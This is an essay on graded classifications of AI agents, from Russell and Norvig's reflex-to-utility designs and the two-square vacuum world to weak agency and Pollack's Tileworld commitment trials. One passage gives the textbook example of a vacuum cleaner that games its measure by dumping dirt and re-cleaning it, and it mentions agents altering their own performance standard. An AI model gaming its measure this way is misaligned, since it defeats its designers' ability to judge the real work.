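# Graded agent typologies in classical AI and multi-agent systems research

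## Why researchers began to grade agents

A graded agent typology classifies artificial systems by how much of some property they have, such as independence from their users or the ability to plan, learn or deal with other systems. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, multi-agent systems (the study of programs that interact with one another) and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) built many such schemes between the late 1970s and the early 2000s. Some began as textbook chapters, others came from engineers who had to decide what a human operator should still do by hand, and a few came from people who were tired of software advertising.

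Writers on AI today often describe a system by its agenticness profile, meaning its position on several graded dimensions of agency. Some of these dimensions closely resemble those in older schemes. It is not obvious which dimensions these writers borrowed, which they reached independently, and which are new.

### A vacuum cleaner and some vocabulary

The broadest definition of an agent comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program receives and sends strings of bits.

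A later edition of the chapter, again titled *Intelligent Agents*, illustrates the idea with a vacuum cleaner whose environment consists of two squares, A and B, and any dirt on them. At each moment, its sensors deliver one percept, which indicates which square the machine is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. The machine can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. The percept sequence is the ordered list of all percepts received so far.

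An agent function maps every possible percept sequence to an action. For the vacuum cleaner, one such function is "suck if this square is dirty, otherwise move to the other one". Written as a table, it begins with four rows (A and clean, go right; A and dirty, suck; B and clean, go left; B and dirty, suck) and continues with a row for every longer sequence of percepts. There are 4^t sequences of length t, so a table for the first ten steps needs 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 rows, which is impractical to build. The agent program is the code that actually runs, and here it needs only three lines: if the square is dirty, suck; if it is clean and the machine is at A, go right; if it is clean and the machine is at B, go left. This program produces the same behaviour as the table, so both implement the same agent function, which specifies what the machine does but not how it does it.

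This definition includes ordinary objects. Russell and Norvig's own example in 1995 is a clock, a "degenerate" agent with an empty percept sequence, which moves its hands no matter what happens around it. In the later edition they use a pocket calculator, which displays a 4 when someone types in 2 + 2, but concede that viewing it as an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. They kept the notion broad deliberately, as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Distinguishing a planning robot from a clock then requires either a narrower definition or some way of saying how much of an agent each one is, and researchers in the 1990s tried both.

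### The decade of the agents

*The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse* (1998) traces the first technical use of "agent" in AI to 1959, when it meant the small constituents, also known as demons, of a larger self-organizing behaviour. Marvin Minsky still used the word in roughly that way in 1985, for the mindless parts that together make up a mind. Ten years later, people used it to mean a clever assistant, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier sense.

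Several research communities took up the word "agent" at about the same time. Distributed AI, which studies problem-solving programs that work together, used it for the individual programs. Roboticists used it for machines that have to cope with a physical and partly unpredictable world, and interface designers used it for software that carries out a user's wishes. People who worked on concurrent systems associated it with a self-contained process that keeps its own state and exchanges messages. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) also named databases and manufacturing automation as fields that used the term, and concluded that it had become meaningless unless a writer said which notion of agenthood was meant. Shoham said the same of "software agent" in a later chapter.

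In everyday use, an agent can be one who acts or one who acts on behalf of somebody else, as a travel agent does. Shoham thought that AI had almost lost the second meaning outside the work on interfaces. Most AI researchers meant something that runs continuously and autonomously among other processes and agents, where "autonomously" meant only that it does not need constant human guidance. Franklin and Graesser chose the first meaning as the more basic because acting for another presupposes acting. Their logic is fair, but the choice of meaning affects what to grade. Abilities are the natural thing to grade if an agent is simply something that acts, but if it is a representative, one also wants to know how much authority it has and from whom, which a list of abilities does not include.

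Commercial interest made the confusion worse. The consultancy Ovum predicted an agent industry worth about US$3.5 billion worldwide by 2000, and software companies had already begun to relabel their products as agents. Foner (1993), in *What's An Agent, Anyway?*, described a "buzzword frenzy" and gave examples. Magnet's publisher advertised it as the first intelligent agent for the Macintosh, but Foner described it as essentially a file-finder. At Your Service, a "Personal Assistant" named Phil, spoke a greeting when the computer started, announced new email and, every few minutes, reminded the user to stop typing. At an October 1992 symposium on agents at MIT, which drew at least a thousand people, one speaker presented a version of the Lotus spreadsheet for groups of users. Foner considered it respectable technology but not an agent. Academics also relabeled existing work. *Other Points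 of View*, a short web page on the meaning of the term, records its author's surprise that a classic expert system (a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow field) was presented as an agent at a 1994 symposium of the AAAI, the American AI association.

Carl Hewitt developed the "actors" formalism, an early model of computation by message passing. At the Thirteenth International Workshop on Distributed AI, he remarked that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for people in agent-based computing in just the way that "what is intelligence?" is embarrassing for mainstream AI. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) opened their discussion of definitions in *Intelligent agents* with this remark. They thought disagreement about terminology hardly mattered if many people were building useful applications, but they feared that "agent" would become a "noise" term, open to abuse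 and misuse, and that researchers would confuse one another. They therefore separated a weak notion of agency (autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness) from a stronger one that adds mental terms such as belief and intention.

Other findings from about the same time suggest that the fear was reasonable. Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions of an agent. One required only sensing and acting, another required the ability to hold dialogues and negotiate, and a third required action in the real world, which excludes software altogether. The software agents mailing list declined in its FAQ to give an authoritative definition. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition came from the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that this was true of their own.

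*What is an agent?*, a chapter of a survey written at BT Labs, the research arm of British Telecom, sees no chance of a consensus on what the word means. One reason it gives is that agent researchers do not own the word, which estate agents and travel agents were using long before them. Another is that even within software, the word covers a heterogeneous body of work. The chapter gives a definition for "when we really have to", but prefers to treat "agent" as an umbrella term and list the types it covers. Franklin and Graesser instead proposed a strict definition, warned that it must fail around the edges, and then described humans as being at the high end of agency and a thermostat at the low end. Both approaches moved from asking whether something is an agent to asking what kind of agent it is or how much agency it has.

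### Ladders, checklists and profiles

A graded scheme, which here means any classification by degree, can take three forms. They differ in what one can conclude from them when comparing two systems.

A *ladder* is a single ordered series of steps in which every system has a place, so for any two systems, either one ranks higher or they rank equally. The textbook sequence from reflex agents to utility-based agents is usually read as a ladder. So are the philosopher Daniel Dennett's grades of "intentional system", in which a first-order system has beliefs and desires, and a second-order system also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires.

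A *checklist* is a set of properties that a system either has or lacks. One system ranks above another only if it has every property the other has and at least one more. This ranking is only a partial order, because it leaves two systems unranked when each has a property the other lacks.

A *profile* gives each system a position on several dimensions, each with its own steps. One system ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A checklist is a profile in which every dimension has only two steps, absent and present.

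Three invented systems, all of which run continuously, show the difference. A greenhouse controller opens vents and runs pumps by fixed rules, without anyone's approval. A mail filter moves messages into folders without asking, learns from its user's corrections, and shows a daily list of its moves so that the user can undo them. A meeting scheduler exchanges proposals with other people's schedulers, does not learn, and waits for its user's approval before adding a meeting to the calendar.

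Suppose the ladder has three rungs. On rung 1 the system acts only after approval, on rung 2 it acts but its actions can be undone, and on rung 3 it acts with no user involved. The checklist covers whether a system runs continuously, learns, and communicates with other programs. The profile gives a score from 0 to 3 for each of learning, communication, and independence from the user's approval.

| System | Ladder | Checklist | Profile (independence, learning, communication) |
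|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse controller | Rung 3 | Runs continuously | 3, 0, 0 |
| Mail filter | Rung 2 | Runs continuously, learns | 2, 2, 0 |
| Meeting scheduler | Rung 1 | Runs continuously, communicates | 1, 0, 3 |

The ladder ranks all three systems, with the greenhouse controller highest. The checklist ranks the controller below the other two and cannot rank the filter against the scheduler. The profile cannot rank any pair, because each system scores higher than each of the others on at least one dimension.

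Adding up the scores produces a ranking, but the order depends on the weights someone chose. With equal weights, the controller gets 3 and the filter and scheduler get 4 each. If independence counts three times as much, the controller gets 9, the filter 8 and the scheduler 6, which puts the controller back in first place. Counting the ticks on a checklist has the same defect, because it gives every property equal weight, but the choice of weights is less visible.

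Franklin and Graesser proposed classifying agents by the subset of properties they have, which produces a hierarchy based on set inclusion: mobile, learning agents are a subclass of mobile agents. They also described the scheme as a matrix with one dimension for each feature. The survey *What is an agent?* holds that agents exist in a "truly multi-dimensional space", but for clarity it reduces that space to a single list of seven types, which it acknowledges is to some degree arbitrary. One reviewer of the survey had wanted two dimensions because the list mixed agents defined by what they do with agents defined by the technology inside them. The survey's reply partly accepts this objection, though I think the exchange is too short to read as full agreement. The objection is serious and applies well beyond this list.

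### Design, behaviour and the division of work

The property a scheme grades matters as much as the scheme's form. A scheme may grade a system's inner design, its observed behaviour, or how the system and a human divide the work.

An agent's design corresponds to its agent program, and its behaviour to its agent function. Russell and Norvig illustrate the difference with the square-root key on a calculator. A table of roots and a few lines of Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step, can give the same answers to 15 decimal places. Anyone who grades only behaviour must therefore give both the same mark. Grading the design can distinguish them, but the grader has to open the device or trust its maker's description. Behaviour is also hard to test completely. In principle, one could recover an agent function by trying every percept sequence and noting the response,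 but even the two-square vacuum cleaner has over a million sequences of ten percepts, so testers try a few cases and guess at the rest.

The division of work between person and machine is also a separate matter. The greenhouse controller could be disconnected from the vents, so that its commands appear on a screen and a gardener presses a button to carry out each one. Its code and its mapping from temperature readings to commands would be unchanged, but it would drop from the top rung of the ladder to the bottom because a person now has to carry out its commands. Grading the division of work therefore requires looking at the working arrangement, which can't be determined from the code or a laboratory test of the controller.

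The word "autonomous" is easily applied to any of these objects, but it has two current meanings. For Russell and Norvig, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They imagine a clock whose maker knew that the owner would fly to Australia on a certain date and built in a mechanism to reset the hands at the right moment. The clock would behave perfectly, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the designer. They give the other meaning in a footnote: "not under the immediate control of a human", as in "autonomous land vehicle". The greenhouse controller, reconnected to its vents, is as autonomous as a machine can be in this second sense, but has almost no autonomy in the first because its designer fixed every rule in advance.

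A single checklist can also mix properties that describe different things. In Franklin and Graesser's table, "responds in a timely fashion" describes behavior that an observer can time with a stopwatch. Whether a system is a continuously running process depends on how it is built and run, and whether it "exercises control over its own actions" depends at least partly on who else can approve or stop them. Two systems may therefore have the same number of ticks for quite different kinds of reasons.

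## From reflex agents to utility-based and learning agents

Franklin and Graesser counted 200 colleges and universities using Russell and Norvig's textbook in 1995, so a great many students first met the idea of different kinds of agent in its second chapter. In the first edition, that chapter sorts agents by their programs into four designs: simple reflex agents, agents that keep track of the world, goal-based agents and utility-based agents. By the third edition (2010), Russell and Norvig had renamed the second design "model-based reflex agents". Lecture slides for the University of Maryland's course CMSC 421 (2010), which follow the book, list the four "in order of increasing generality". Each design corrects a failure of the one before it, so the list looks like a progression.

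### Four programs for a taxi

Russell and Norvig start with the table-driven agent, which stores every percept it has received and looks up the whole sequence in a table that gives the action. Nobody could write this program for any serious task, because the table would be too large. Guettas, in *General Introduction*, course notes based on the third edition, gives the table's size as the sum of |P|^t for t from 1 to T, where |P| is the number of possible percepts and T is the number of percepts the agent will ever receive. This sum gave the 1,398,100 rows for ten steps of the two-square vacuum cleaner. For chess, the table has at least 10^150 rows, and for an automated taxi with one 640 × 480 camera running for an hour, the number of rows has roughly 250 billion digits.

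A simple reflex agent replaces the table with condition–action rules. One of the taxi's rules is "if the car in front is braking, start braking". The program turns the current camera image into a short description of the situation, finds the first rule whose condition fits, and carries out that rule's action. It keeps nothing from one percept to the next. One rule can replace a vast number of table rows because the taxi should respond the same way to every image of a braking car.

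The current image may not contain enough information, though. A single frame is enough if the car in front has a centrally mounted brake light. But older cars arrange their tail lights, brake lights and turn signals in different ways, so one frame often doesn't show whether the car is braking. A reflex taxi behind such a car would either brake continuously or never brake.

A model-based reflex agent fixes this by keeping an internal state, a running estimate of the state of the world. To detect brake lights, it only has to store the previous frame, so it can tell when two red lights come on together. To change lanes, the taxi also needs to estimate where the cars it can't currently see are. The program updates its estimate using the new percept, its own last action, and a model of how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer than it was a moment ago) and what the agent's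 actions do (turning the wheel clockwise turns the car right). The estimate can be wrong, for example when a large truck hides the cause of a hold-up. The agent still uses rules to choose its action, but it now matches them against the estimated state and not just the latest image.

Rules of this kind suit one destination. At a junction the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the correct choice depends on where the passenger wants to go. A goal-based agent stores a description of the situations it should bring about. It uses the model to predict the result of each action, and picks an action, or a long sequence of actions, that ends in a goal state. Sending the goal-based taxi somewhere else requires only a new goal, whereas the designer of a reflex taxi would have to replace all the rules about turning. When it rains, the goal-based taxi can update its knowledge of how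 well its brakes work, which changes every decision that depends on braking, while the reflex taxi needs many new rules.

Model-based reflex agents and goal-based agents differ less than they seem to, because both can store a goal. Russell and Norvig's model-based reflex taxi can store the fact that it is driving home, and have a rule to buy petrol on the way if the tank is less than half full. A goal-based agent would also use the destination to evaluate predicted outcomes, which the reflex taxi never does.

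A state either satisfies a goal or doesn't, so goals alone can't distinguish between routes that reach the same destination, even if some are faster, safer or cheaper than others. A utility-based agent stores a utility function, which assigns a number to each state or sequence of states. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

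Suppose a taxi can reach the airport by motorway, which takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise, or by back roads, which always take 30. Both routes achieve the goal "be at the airport", so the goal gives no basis for choosing between them. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway has an expected utility of −(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) = −24 and the back roads have −30, so the taxi takes the motorway. If the passenger would miss a flight by arriving after 45 minutes, and the utility function subtracts another 100 for a missed flight, the motorway drops to −34 and the taxi takes the back roads. A utility function handles both situations in which Russell and Norvig consider goals inadequate, when goals such as speed and safety conflict and when the agent cannot be certain of achieving any of them.

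Russell and Norvig describe the utility function as an internal version of the performance measure, the external standard the designer uses to judge the agent. A program can therefore maximize its utility and still do something silly if the designer chose the wrong measure. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up can score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. They prefer to award a point for each clean square at each time step, which also makes the two-square world easy to score.

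### Scoring the vacuum cleaner

The machine runs for 1,000 steps. Clean squares stay clean, sucking always works, and the sensors detect only the machine's location and whether that square is dirty. If both squares start dirty, the three-rule reflex program sucks, moves, sucks, and then shuttles between the squares. It earns 1 point on each of the first two steps and 2 points on each of the remaining 998, or 1,998 in total. No program could do better, because cleaning both squares takes at least three actions.

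If the performance measure also subtracts one point for every move, as it does in another set of slides on the chapter, the first three steps score 1, 0 and 2 points. On each of the other 997 steps, the shuttling machine gains 2 points and loses 1, so it finishes with 1,000. A program that remembers it has cleaned both squares stops after the third step and finishes with 3 + 997 × 2 = 1,997.

This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of memory, since a program without memory has options other than shuttling. The table below gives the average score over all eight starting positions (two locations, and each square clean or dirty). The scores are calculated from the rules. Every program sucks up any dirt on its own square.

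| What the program does on a clean square | Uses memory? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | No | 1,000 |
| Never moves | No | 1,500 |
| Moves from A, stays on B | No | 1,749 |
| Moves at random, one time in 45 | No | 1,955 |
| Moves until it has checked both squares, then stops | Yes | 1,998 |

Russell and Norvig call randomizing a useful trick for simple reflex agents, but expect more sophisticated deterministic agents to do much better in most cases. Here, the agent with memory scores only 43 points more than one with a well-chosen random rule. If each percept reported the state of both squares, memory would add nothing, because a simple reflex program with the rule "if both are clean, do nothing" would average 1,999. Memory compensates for what the sensors miss, so its value depends on the environment as well as on the program.

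The same world without a location sensor gives another example of the remedy. A machine that always moves left from a clean square fails forever if it starts on A, and one that always moves right fails forever if it starts on B. The Maryland slides add one stored variable, the machine's location, which the program sets to A at the start and changes whenever the machine moves. The slides also cover the case where the machine actually starts on B. It tries to move right, stays where it is, and correctly records its location as B, so the mistaken assumption wastes one step.

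Letting dirt return shows what utility adds to a goal. In one exercise in the third edition, each clean square has a 10% chance of becoming dirty at every step. If moving still loses points and new dirt appears after each step is scored, the program that checks both squares and then stops moving ends with about 1,010 points. It keeps cleaning the square under it but never returns to the other. The shuttling program gets about 1,070 points, because the penalty for moving cancels nearly all the extra points it earns.

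The goal "both squares clean" is little help in choosing between them because it doesn't specify how long a possibly dirty square has to wait before a trip is worth one point. A utility function measures the trip and the dirt in the same units, and the model supplies the probabilities. A square left clean *n* steps ago, for example, is still clean with probability 0.9^n. Among programs that clean their own square first and otherwise leave after a fixed interval, the best leaves on every fifth step and scores about 1,540. If dirt returns at a rate of 1%, the best interval is 15 steps and the score is about 1,860. A utility-based program can work out the new interval as soon as its model changes. A reflex program with a counter and the rule "leave on every fifth step" would match it at the 10% rate, but at the 1% rate it would keep the old interval and score about 1,770.

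### Learning

The 1995 chapter treats learning as desirable but has no learning agent among its types. The third edition devotes a subsection to one, so Russell and Norvig added it after 1995, most likely in the second edition in 2003. MIT's *A General Model of Learning Agents* (2004), a page of recitation notes, lists the same parts for a learning agent. Russell and Norvig trace the general design back at least to 1978 work by Buchanan and colleagues, with Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as an early example.

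A learning agent has four parts. The *performance element* takes in percepts and chooses actions, which is all the earlier designs do. The *critic* evaluates the agent's results against a fixed standard. The *learning element* uses that evaluation to change the performance element. The *problem generator* suggests actions that may be worse in the short run but will produce useful experience.

In the taxi, the performance element might make a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic. The critic observes other drivers swearing, and the learning element adds a rule against such turns. The problem generator might propose trying the brakes on several road surfaces. The performance standard has to come from outside the agent, because a chess program can receive a percept that it has checkmated its opponent, but the percept does not indicate that checkmate is good. Russell and Norvig also insist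 that the agent must not be able to alter the standard, since it could then fit it to its own behaviour.

Any of the four taxi programs can serve as the performance element of a learning agent, so learning is not a fifth level. A reflex taxi can improve by learning the rule against sharp turns. A model-based taxi can learn how much it slows down when it brakes on a wet road by comparing its prediction with what happens. A utility-based taxi that gets no tips from badly shaken passengers can learn to assign a lower utility to violent manoeuvres, provided the performance standard counts lost tips as bad. A reflex taxi that learns and a utility-based taxi that doesn't each have a feature the other lacks, so ranking them would need a further argument about which feature matters more.

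### Problems with the ladder

A lookup table can reproduce the behavior of any of these programs for a limited number of steps. For example, a table that lists what the utility-based vacuum cleaner does after every possible sequence of up to ten percepts has 1,398,100 rows. A table-driven agent using it will behave identically for ten steps, despite having no model, goals or utility function. The same works for a learning agent, as long as the critic's information reaches it through the percepts. For programs that choose at random, the table has to list probabilities instead of single actions. The table-driven agent has no obvious place on the ladder, because it remembers more than a model-based reflex agent but only looks up answers that its designer worked out in advance.

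Such tables are sometimes small enough to build. An exercise in the 1995 edition asks for one that cleans a two-by-two grid in at most nine steps. With three on-off sensors, the table needs 153,391,688 rows, but ignoring two of the sensors reduces this to 1,022. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that a table can implement the desired behaviour, but they want programs that achieve the same result without the table's impossible size or its rigidity when the environment changes.

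The ladder therefore grades programs, and an agent's grade is little guide to its behaviour unless it is a simple reflex agent. Unless it chooses at random, a simple reflex agent must give the same response every time it receives the same percept, so an observer who sees two different responses to the same percept can rule it out. With four percepts and four actions, such an agent can behave in only 4^4 = 256 ways. An agent with memory has 4^20 possible ways, about 1.1 trillion, of responding to just the first two percepts. *Agents and Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, gives an everyday example of behaviour that needs memory. The agent orders 48 rolls when the stock falls below 60 and the current price is more than 10% under its 20-day average, so it has to remember past prices. But with enough memory and the right rules, a model-based reflex agent can do whatever a goal-based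 or utility-based agent does, so an observer cannot tell these three designs apart by their actions alone.

A further difficulty with the utility-based rung is that, as Russell and Norvig point out, any rational agent can be described as having a utility function, because it must behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of one. Their three-rule vacuum program is rational when moving is free, yet its code contains no utility function. If "utility-based" meant only that a utility function fits the agent's choices, this reflex program would belong on the top rung. To qualify for that rung, an agent must therefore have an explicit utility function stored in its program and use it to compare actions. *Agents*, from the same textbook as the example of the rolls, takes the looser view that whether an agent has preferences is "a modeling assumption", which may suit a dog in one application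 and not in another. That view works for predicting behaviour, but it can't support a ranking of designs.

Explicit values don't guarantee the lower rungs either. The clearest case is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards without building a model of what its actions do. One standard method, Q-learning, stores a number Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, as an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and then choosing well. After each action, it adjusts the number by the rule

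Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there, α is the size of the adjustment and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the two-square vacuum world with four percepts and four actions, the whole store is a grid of 16 numbers. Apart from occasional experiments, the program finds the row for the current percept and takes the action with the highest number.

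This program has graded values, like a utility-based agent, but it lacks the internal state and the model introduced two levels lower, and it responds to the current percept much as a simple reflex agent does. *Components to be Learned*, a page of course notes, lists the desirability of states and the desirability of actions as separate things to learn. The distinction matters here because an agent that chooses by the value of states must predict which state each action will lead to, while one that stores values for actions can compare them directly. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig label two of their diagrams "model-based, goal-based" and "model-based, utility-based". Taken at face value, these labels treat the model and the standard of choice as separate parts of the design, which is a start toward describing an agent by a profile.

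In the third edition, Russell and Norvig also classify agent programs by how they represent the world, distinguishing three kinds of representation in order of increasing expressiveness. An atomic representation treats each state as an indivisible unit, such as the name of the city the taxi is in. A factored representation splits the state into variables, such as position, fuel and money for tolls. A structured representation also contains objects and the relations between them, such as a loose cow blocking a truck that is reversing into a farm. The choice of representation is independent of the four agent designs, since a goal-based route planner can manage with city names alone while a reflex taxi might need to recognize the cow.

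Russell and Norvig would presumably offer the same defence they give for their broad definition of an agent, that it is a tool for analysis. They treat the four designs similarly, holding that the appropriate program depends on the environment and that the designs differ in efficiency, compactness and flexibility. In an exercise in the 1995 edition, students match designs, including the lookup table, to tasks such as controlling a refinery or tutoring English. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt under constant light, and must either accept or reject each one, may need only rules.

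That is a good answer to anyone who uses the sequence to decide which of two products is more of an agent. It is a weaker answer to the problem of Q-learning, because the four types have no natural place for a program that has values but no model. That gap matters even to someone who only wants a list of designs.

### Earlier sequences

Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson had published a sequence of agent designs eight years before the first edition. Chapter 13 of their *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987; contents listed on ProofWiki) goes from tropistic agents to hysteretic agents, knowledge-level agents, stepped knowledge-level agents and finally deliberate agents. A tropistic agent, named after the way plants turn towards light, responds only to what it currently senses. A hysteretic agent also has an internal state, so its past affects what it does. A knowledge-level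 agent's internal state is a database of sentences in formal logic, and a deliberate agent chooses its actions by drawing inferences from such a database.

Genesereth and Nilsson's first two agents correspond closely to Russell and Norvig's simple reflex agent and reflex agent with internal state. Genesereth and Nilsson then refine how an agent represents and reasons with its knowledge, while Russell and Norvig turn to its goals and how it weighs outcomes. In the historical notes to their 1995 chapter, Russell and Norvig don't mention Genesereth and Nilsson. They trace the idea of mapping percepts to actions back to economics and to behaviourist psychology, which described organisms by stimulus and response, and credit the later functionalist school with introducing internal states. In the third edition's notes, they call Genesereth and Nilsson's discussion of agents "an influential exception"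 in a field that had mostly studied isolated components, such as theorem-provers and vision systems. The close resemblance suggests a debt, but the acknowledgement came late and doesn't specify what Russell and Norvig took.

José Brustoloni's 1991 scheme, as Franklin and Graesser describe it, has fewer levels, with learning at the top. Regulation agents react to each input as it arrives and always have a response ready, but they neither plan nor learn. Planning agents work out what to do, and Brustoloni divides them by method into problem-solving agents, case-based agents, agents that use operations research (mathematical methods for optimizing decisions) and randomizing agents. Adaptive agents both plan and learn, and have the same subdivisions.

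In Brustoloni's three classes, only agents that plan can learn. A thermostat that adjusts its switching point based on how long the room takes to warm up would learn without planning, so it would fit none of them. Russell and Norvig's later classification can describe it as a reflex agent with a learning element.

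## Weak agency: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness

The sequences that run from reflex agents to learning or deliberate agents sort systems by their internal program. Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency does not specify the program. They offered it in 1995 as perhaps the most general use of the word "agent", and it covers any hardware or (more usually) software system with four properties.

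*Autonomy* means the system operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has "some kind of control" over its actions and internal state. A greenhouse controller that opens its own vents is autonomous in this sense, but a radio-controlled toy car is not, because a person chooses every movement.

*Social ability* means that the system interacts with other agents, and possibly humans, through some kind of agent-communication language, a shared format for messages such as requests and offers. Unlike the greenhouse controller, the meeting scheduler has social ability because it exchanges proposals with other schedulers.

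*Reactivity* means that the system perceives its environment and responds to changes in time. A thermostat is reactive, but a route planner that needs an hour to find the best way through traffic is not, because the traffic may change before it finishes. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) describe this failure in the AI planners of the 1970s and early 1980s. A program with "calculative rationality" eventually produces the action that would have been optimal when it began computing, by which time the action may be useless.

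*Pro-activeness* means that the system not only responds to events but also takes the initiative in pursuing goals. In one of the imagined scenes that open the 1995 paper, an assistant program sees an email accepting its user's conference paper and starts comparing travel options without being asked. A program that only announces new mail lacks this property.

A system needs all four properties to count as a weak agent. In lecture slides for his textbook, Wooldridge gives the practical reason that removing any one of them leaves "software you already have". The examples above mostly support this. Industrial controllers work without social ability, mail notifiers without initiative, and the old planners without timely responses. Autonomy is harder to remove by itself, because a system that takes the initiative is already doing something nobody told it to do. The closest example is probably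 an assistant that takes the initiative in suggesting trips but cannot book one without approval, and so has no control over the result. Because the properties overlap, having all four does not provide four independent pieces of evidence that a system is an agent.

Researchers also used the term more loosely than the list implies. Wooldridge and Jennings give Genesereth and Ketchpel as an example of people who use the weak notion, quoting their 1994 statement that agents "can be as simple as subroutines". But an ordinary subroutine isn't autonomous, because it runs whenever another part of the program calls it and doesn't control whether it runs.

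### Attributes outside the core

Wooldridge and Jennings list four other attributes that researchers sometimes discuss. Mobility is the ability to move around an electronic network. Veracity is the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information. Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask. Rationality is, "crudely", the assumption that an agent acts to achieve its goals and not to frustrate them, as far as its beliefs permit.

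Wooldridge and Jennings don't explain why they leave mobility, veracity and benevolence outside the core, but their definitions suggest some reasons. Mobility concerns where a program runs, and a scheduler that never leaves its own computer can negotiate just as well by sending messages. Veracity and benevolence are assumptions that a theorist makes about a group of agents. Two bidding programs in an auction are still agents even though they want the same item and may bluff about what they would pay. Benevolence is also hard to reconcile with autonomy, since an agent that always tries to do what others ask has little control over its own actions.

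The definitions of rationality and veracity also both mention what an agent believes or knows, so they use the mental vocabulary that separates strong agency from weak. Wooldridge's slides for the second edition of his textbook place both properties under the strong notion, together with learning.

### Flexible autonomous action

In 1998, Jennings and colleagues rearranged the four properties into a single definition of an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that is "capable of flexible autonomous action in order to meet its design objectives". *Situated* means the system receives sensory input from its environment and can act to change it, which is close to the textbook's broad definition of an agent. *Autonomous* keeps its meaning from 1995. *Flexible* means responsive, pro-active and social, so an agent must have the other three properties to count as flexible.

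A system can fail to meet the definition in several ways. MYCIN, an expert system that advised on infectious diseases, was not situated, because it relied on a user to type in information, and it advised a third party instead of acting. A thermostat is situated and autonomous but not flexible.

Jennings and colleagues also reworded two conditions. Agents should take the initiative "where appropriate" and interact with others "when appropriate", either to finish their own work or to help others with theirs. A backup program would not become more flexible by sending messages to every other program on the network. How much initiative or interaction is appropriate presumably depends on the design objectives, but a system still needs the capacity for both. Jennings and colleagues hold that agents differ from expert systems, distributed systems and object-oriented programs by having all the attributes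 in one piece of software.

The 1998 version of social ability no longer mentions a communication language. This affects systems such as Steels's simulated Mars explorers, described in Wooldridge's slides. The explorers search for clusters of rock samples using five simple rules, one of which is to follow any heavily trodden path away from the spaceship. They achieve near-optimal cooperation, although none of the rules involves sending a message. They plausibly have social ability under the 1998 wording, but under the 1995 wording they have it only if a trodden path counts as "some kind of" language.

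### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Reactivity and pro-activeness can conflict. A delivery robot that reconsiders its errand every time something moves may never finish it, but if it never reconsiders, it may carry a parcel to an office that has already closed. Deliberation also takes time, and Schut and Wooldridge point out in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that an agent cannot deliberate indefinitely because at some point it has to act.

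David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this conflict experimentally in 1991. They compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They used a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had built for such experiments. An agent moves tiles to holes, avoids obstacles and scores points for each hole it fills. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, so a hole may vanish while the agent is on its way there. Kinny and Georgeff found that commitment to existing goals was an effective way to control an agent's reasoning.

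In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld. The original agent could push only one tile at a time, and its only goal was to fill holes. The new one could carry several tiles, but burned fuel faster the more it carried and had to refuel at a "gas station". It could also build stockpiles, and it earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack made these changes because the original world gave an agent very little to deliberate about.

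Her agents used *filtering*, which screened out new options that conflicted with goals they had already adopted, unless an option looked important enough to trigger an override. She tested 14 degrees of commitment, from an agent that seldom reconsidered before completing its plan to one that stopped to weigh every change it perceived. She ran each at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials per combination, or 7,854 trials in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

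More committed agents tended to score higher. The table gives Pollack's comparison of the most and least committed agents. The *t* value is the difference between their average scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference. With this many trials, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
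| *t* | 1.12 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 4.13 | 5.73 | 6.69 | 7.00 | 4.91 | 3.16 | 2.26 | 0.71 |

The committed agent did significantly better at nine of the eleven rates, though Pollack calls the difference "not enormous". In the slowest world, scores varied too much from trial to trial for the difference to be significant, because an agent sometimes completed every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

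The advantage also rose, peaked and fell as the world sped up, but never became negative. Pollack attributes the rise to the time reasoning takes. A faster world presents more options and leaves less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But an agent in a fast world also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each success or missed opportunity matters more. She also found that, beyond a certain point, extra commitment brought no further improvement and extra caution did no further harm.

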